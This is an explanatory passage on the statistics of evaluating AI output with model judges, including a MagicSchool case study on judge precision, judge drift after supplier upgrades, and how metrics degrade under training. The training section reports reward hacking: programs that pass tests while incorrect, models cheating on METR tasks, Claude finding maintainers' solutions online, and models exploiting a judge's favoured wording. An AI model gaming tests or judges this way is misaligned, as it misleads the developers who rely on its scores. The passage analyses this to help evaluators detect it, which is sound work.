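Suppose 0.1% of answers fail, and a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers. Among 100,000 answers, 100 fail and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 sound answers, so only 95 of its 2,093 flags, or 4.5%, are correct.

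Such a judge can still save a lot of time. If a person needs five minutes per answer, finding one failure by reading at random takes about 83 hours, while reading only flagged answers takes less than two. But the share of flagged answers greatly overstates the failure rate, since it is about 2.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. Correcting for false alarms requires knowing their rate very precisely. If the evaluator thought it was 1.9% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be about 0.2%, twice the true figure.

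MagicSchool had this problem. Its 21 judges each checked the same 2,482 test cases, for a total of about 52,000 verdicts. They raised 4,002 flags, but only 24 (0.6%) were correct. After Rohlfs and colleagues changed the system, it raised 88 flags, and 43 (48.9%) were correct. Those 43 failures are about 0.08% of the verdicts, close to the rate in the example above.

For most criteria, they now have the same judge score each answer up to five times, and the system flags the answer only if every run finds a failure. They also chose a model for each criterion and rewrote many of the rubrics so that an answer fails only if the fault is unambiguous or affects the whole answer. Before the rewrite, the sycophancy judge flagged any answer with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if the answer praised and corrected a pupil's work in specific terms.

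To check that the judges still caught serious failures, Rohlfs and colleagues gave them 570 invented answers with obvious faults. The judges caught all of them, but they may now miss moderate failures, which this set didn't include. If a judge flags a moderate failure in 70% of runs, five independent runs will all flag it only 17% of the time. The new rubrics also changed what some judges measure. The judge for shallow answers now flags 0.12% of cases instead of 54.7%, partly because an answer has to be clearly shallow throughout to fail.

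Precision probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers chose the new settings using the same invented test cases they used to measure the result. They also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand.

A model judge's scores can change when its supplier upgrades the underlying model, even if the evaluator changes nothing. After such an upgrade to the judge MagicSchool used to check factual accuracy, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers were no worse. Evaluators should keep the judge's version fixed where they can, and otherwise have it rescore the same set of old answers after every upgrade.

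### Training on the metric

A metric usually becomes less informative once developers train models on it. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed. If quality accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, then choosing answers that score 10 points above average improves real quality by only 6 points on average.

Training can do more damage than this because it changes the answers. A model may learn a way to raise *E* that was rare when the evaluator checked the metric, so the correlation measured then no longer applies. One example is the incorrect programs that passed tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In June 2025, METR described increasingly clear examples of models trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. When METR compared tests with reviews, it excluded runs in which Claude had found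 the maintainers' solution online.

Some metrics are probably harder to exploit than others. A model can't get an invalid proof past a sound proof checker, although it can exploit a badly written theorem statement. A model scored with a checklist might learn to raise its score by mentioning every warning physicians tend to list, even where the warnings don't help the user. A model judge is probably the easiest to exploit, since a model can find whatever wording the judge scores highly.

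A developer can detect when a metric is becoming less useful by having people regularly review a random sample of the answers it approves. Suppose 40% of a model's programs pass their tests before training, and maintainers would accept 80% of those that pass. After training, 70% pass, but maintainers would accept only half of those. The pass rate has risen by 30 percentage points, but the share of all programs that pass and that maintainers would accept has risen by only 3, from 32% to 35%.

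The developer should keep the results of these reviews out of training, but this doesn't fully protect the results, because choosing between versions of a model by their review scores is a weak form of training. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, each on its own sample of 200 programs, and maintainers would accept half of each version's programs. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 6.6 points too high. Reviewing a fresh sample from the chosen version would remove this bias.
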